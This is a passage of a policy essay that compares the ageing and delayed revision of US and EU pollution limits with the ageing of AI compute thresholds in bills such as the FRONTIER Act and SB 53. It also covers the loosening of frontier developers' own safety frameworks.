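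EPA's stated reason for the rescission is procedural. An article on Mondaq quotes the agency as saying that it followed an "unlawful process" in 2024, because it set the limits without first completing a separate decision that the chemicals needed regulating. The New Lede's *EPA walks back PFAS drinking water protections* (2026) adds that EPA says reconsidering the limits could make them stricter. That would take years. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA’s Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS* warns that the proposal could also slow other drinking-water rules, since EPA would have to take two steps in sequence, rather than together as it did in 2024.

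The parties again disagree about cost. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that utilities argue treatment will cost much more than EPA calculated and that their customers will pay for most of it. Better data could settle some of these disputes, but collecting it also depends on politics. Two former EPA officials say the administration has stalled a survey of which industries discharge PFAS in their wastewater (PBS News' *Trump administration stalled a survey of PFAS in wastewater* (2026)). Without the survey, EPA will find it harder to write discharge limits that keep the chemicals out of rivers.

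### Four devices for forcing revision

Lawmakers have tried several ways to stop agencies from putting off revisions. For example, US water permits last at most five years. At renewal, an agency can add stricter limits based on the condition of the river, as Oregon did for Medford. But if the agency is late and the permit holder applied for renewal on time, the old permit usually stays in force, and many agencies have had backlogs. A renewed permit can also contain very old limits. A refinery could have gone through eight five-year permits since 1985, each starting from the same national limits.

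The Clean Air Act requires EPA to review its national air-quality limits every five years. E&E News' *Pruitt goal for reg reviews a bridge too far for EPA* notes that these reviews have sometimes finished years late. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined more than 1,000 deadlines under the Act as a whole and found that EPA had missed 84% of its duties with set dates, by an average of 4.3 years.

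Reviews have changed the limits even when they were late. EPA lowered the yearly limit for fine particles from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012, kept it there in 2020 and lowered it to 9 in 2024. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, E&E News, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit upheld the latest limit in June 2026, although the Trump administration had asked it not to.

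The five-year deadline works mainly because private groups can sue EPA for missing it. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's overview of the air-quality limits, notes that EPA is behind on several reviews but nobody is suing to speed them up. Environmental groups prefer the delay because they expect a review under this administration to produce a result they don't want.

Rules against weakening have no timetable, but they let an agency tighten a standard and make it hard to loosen one. The Safe Drinking Water Act contains such a rule, and EWG, an environmental advocacy group, argues in *Trump EPA guts landmark PFAS tap water protections* (2026) that the PFAS rescission almost certainly breaks it. EPA's procedural argument seems to avoid this rule, because if the 2024 limits were never lawful, removing them might not count as weakening. The law firm Liskow points to *NRDC v. Regan*,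 an earlier case in which the D.C. Circuit restricted EPA's power to withdraw a final decision to regulate a contaminant. The PFAS limits have so far survived a determined attempt to remove them, so the protection has some force. However, an agency that knows it can't easily correct an overly strict limit may hesitate to set any limit when the evidence is thin.

The European Union uses expert documents on the best available techniques for each industry. Companies, governments and environmental groups exchange data on what good plants achieve, and the European Commission turns the results into binding ranges of emissions. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, the Commission aims to update each document within eight years, and national authorities then have four years to bring existing permits into line. The link to permits is stronger than in the United States because authorities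 must reopen permits when a new document is issued. But the Commission has also missed its target. It took 11 years to replace its 2006 document for large power plants and 13 years to replace its 2006 document for waste incinerators.

Under all these arrangements, the old number stays in force if the regulator misses the deadline, so delay benefits whoever prefers the old number. In 1984 Congress reversed this incentive for hazardous waste by banning companies from burying untreated waste unless EPA set treatment standards by fixed dates. The ban gave industry a reason to want the standards finished, and EPA largely met the deadlines.

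### How a compute threshold ages

Compute thresholds should age much faster than discharge limits, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year. If it is roughly threefold, the time for a tenfold fall is:

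log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, so a developer could then produce it with about a tenth of the compute that brings a model under the FRONTIER Act. The estimate is uncertain, though, and the researchers' 95% interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months:

| Halving time | Fall per year | Time from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
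|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 17 months |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 47 months |

The data cover models from 2012 to 2023 and measure how well those models predict text, not whether they can help with a weapon or break into a network. The rate for dangerous abilities today could be quite different. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a threshold would be badly out of date within four years, while many US discharge limits have lasted forty years.

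David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, has the opposite worry. He predicts that Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as frontier models, "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

A simple calculation supports his point about cost. If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, training with 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year (an invented rate), the same training would cost less than $5 million after three years. Many start-ups could afford that, so a law written for a handful of companies might cover hundreds.

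A fixed threshold can therefore become too high for one purpose and too low for another. Lawmakers have to lower it as training becomes more efficient if they want to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, and raise it as computing gets cheaper if they want to cover only the leading developers. Sacks is right that a start-up training a model with 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 2029 will probably be far behind the leaders, but its model may have abilities that only the leaders' models had in 2026.

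How worrying that is depends on how well society has adapted by then. Defenders can use today's best models to fix software flaws before weaker developers catch up, so an old hacking ability may become less dangerous. The ability to help make a pathogen is more likely to stay dangerous over a few years. This favours keeping a low threshold for light duties, such as reporting incidents, and using other tests for the expensive ones. The FRONTIER Act already reserves its audits and verifiers for companies with large revenue and spending, so lowering its compute threshold would burden a start-up much less than Sacks fears Anthropic's draft would.

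### Who can change the number

The EU has the broadest power to update its compute threshold. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI, explains that the European Commission may amend the threshold and add benchmarks as algorithms or hardware improve.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | In which direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Up or down |
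| California SB 53 | Only the legislature, after yearly recommendations from a state agency beginning by 2027 | Up or down |
| FRONTIER Act | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Up only |

The FRONTIER Act lets the agency release companies from the law but never bring more in, which is the reverse of a rule against weakening. This suits someone with Sacks's worry, but it means only Congress can respond when training becomes more efficient. Daniel King proposes letting the agency move the threshold in both directions. Businesses might reasonably fear that an agency with that power would expand its own reach, but Congress could limit how far the threshold may be lowered without its approval.

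A power to revise is also of little use if revision takes too long. According to the institute's paper, a US agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review often adds several months for important rules. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a limit that was right when proposed would be about five times too high (3<sup>1.5</sup> ≈ 5.2) after an 18-month rulemaking. Congress could shorten the procedure by statute or let the agency skip parts of it.

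In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the threshold, and officials had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. A power to adjust only the number would not have prevented this. According to the paper, courts now give agencies less freedom to interpret statutes, so if Congress wants an agency to be able to switch to a different measure, it would have to say so clearly.

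Some legal definitions adjust automatically as technology improves. An early version of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. The compute needed to qualify would have fallen as methods improved, though someone would have had to decide which benchmarks proved equal performance. The final version instead required that training cost more than $100 million, a figure only the legislature could change. Powerful models could therefore have fallen outside the law as computing became cheaper.

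Congress could also write the expected fall in compute into the statute, by cutting the threshold to a third each year unless the agency published a reason not to. As with the hazardous-waste deadlines, an outdated number would not stay in force just because the agency did nothing. But the formula could be wrong. If the compute needed only halved each year, after three years the threshold would be 27 times lower when it should be 8 times lower, and would cover many models it was never meant to. The affected companies would then have a strong incentive to bring the agency evidence, which is easier than relying on the public to notice when a threshold has become too high.

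### Flexible frameworks drift as well

A developer can revise its own safety framework in days, which creates a risk that it will loosen a commitment just as the commitment starts to constrain it. Since the start of 2025, revisions to the three best-known frameworks have loosened some commitments and tightened others.

OpenAI's second *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk of catastrophic harm. It also allowed OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, provided OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Both changes loosened the framework, but after the incidents of 2026 OpenAI made its practice stricter in some respects by cutting training off from the internet and setting its 35-second limit for halting a job.

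Google DeepMind mostly added to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A February 2025 version recommended a level of security for each capability threshold. In September the company extended its safety reviews to some models it uses only internally and added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped the closely related category of persuasion. The two companies had access to much the same evidence but reached opposite conclusions about a similar risk, and no regulator had to decide which was right.

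Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* changed most. In March 2025 the company split its threshold for automated AI research in two and added a higher one for weapons. In May it removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that its next major model would have to meet. About a week later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The narrower wording may have been a more honest description of what the company could achieve, but the timing is what one would expect if a release date were shaping the standard.

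The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's commitment to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that pausing while less careful rivals carried on could make the world less safe. In exchange, it promised regular public risk reports and a published plan for improving safety. Outsiders therefore get more information, but they have lost the clearest promise that the company would act on it. The argument about rivals is serious, and it also supports a law that binds every developer, since a company has less reason to abandon a requirement that its competitors also face.

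SB 53 regulates this drift lightly. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, but no rule prevents it from weakening the framework. Lawmakers could add one by letting developers tighten a commitment immediately but requiring a verifier's approval, with published evidence, before they loosen it. The drinking-water experience suggests that developers will make fewer commitments if they can't easily withdraw them, unless the law also says where they must make one.
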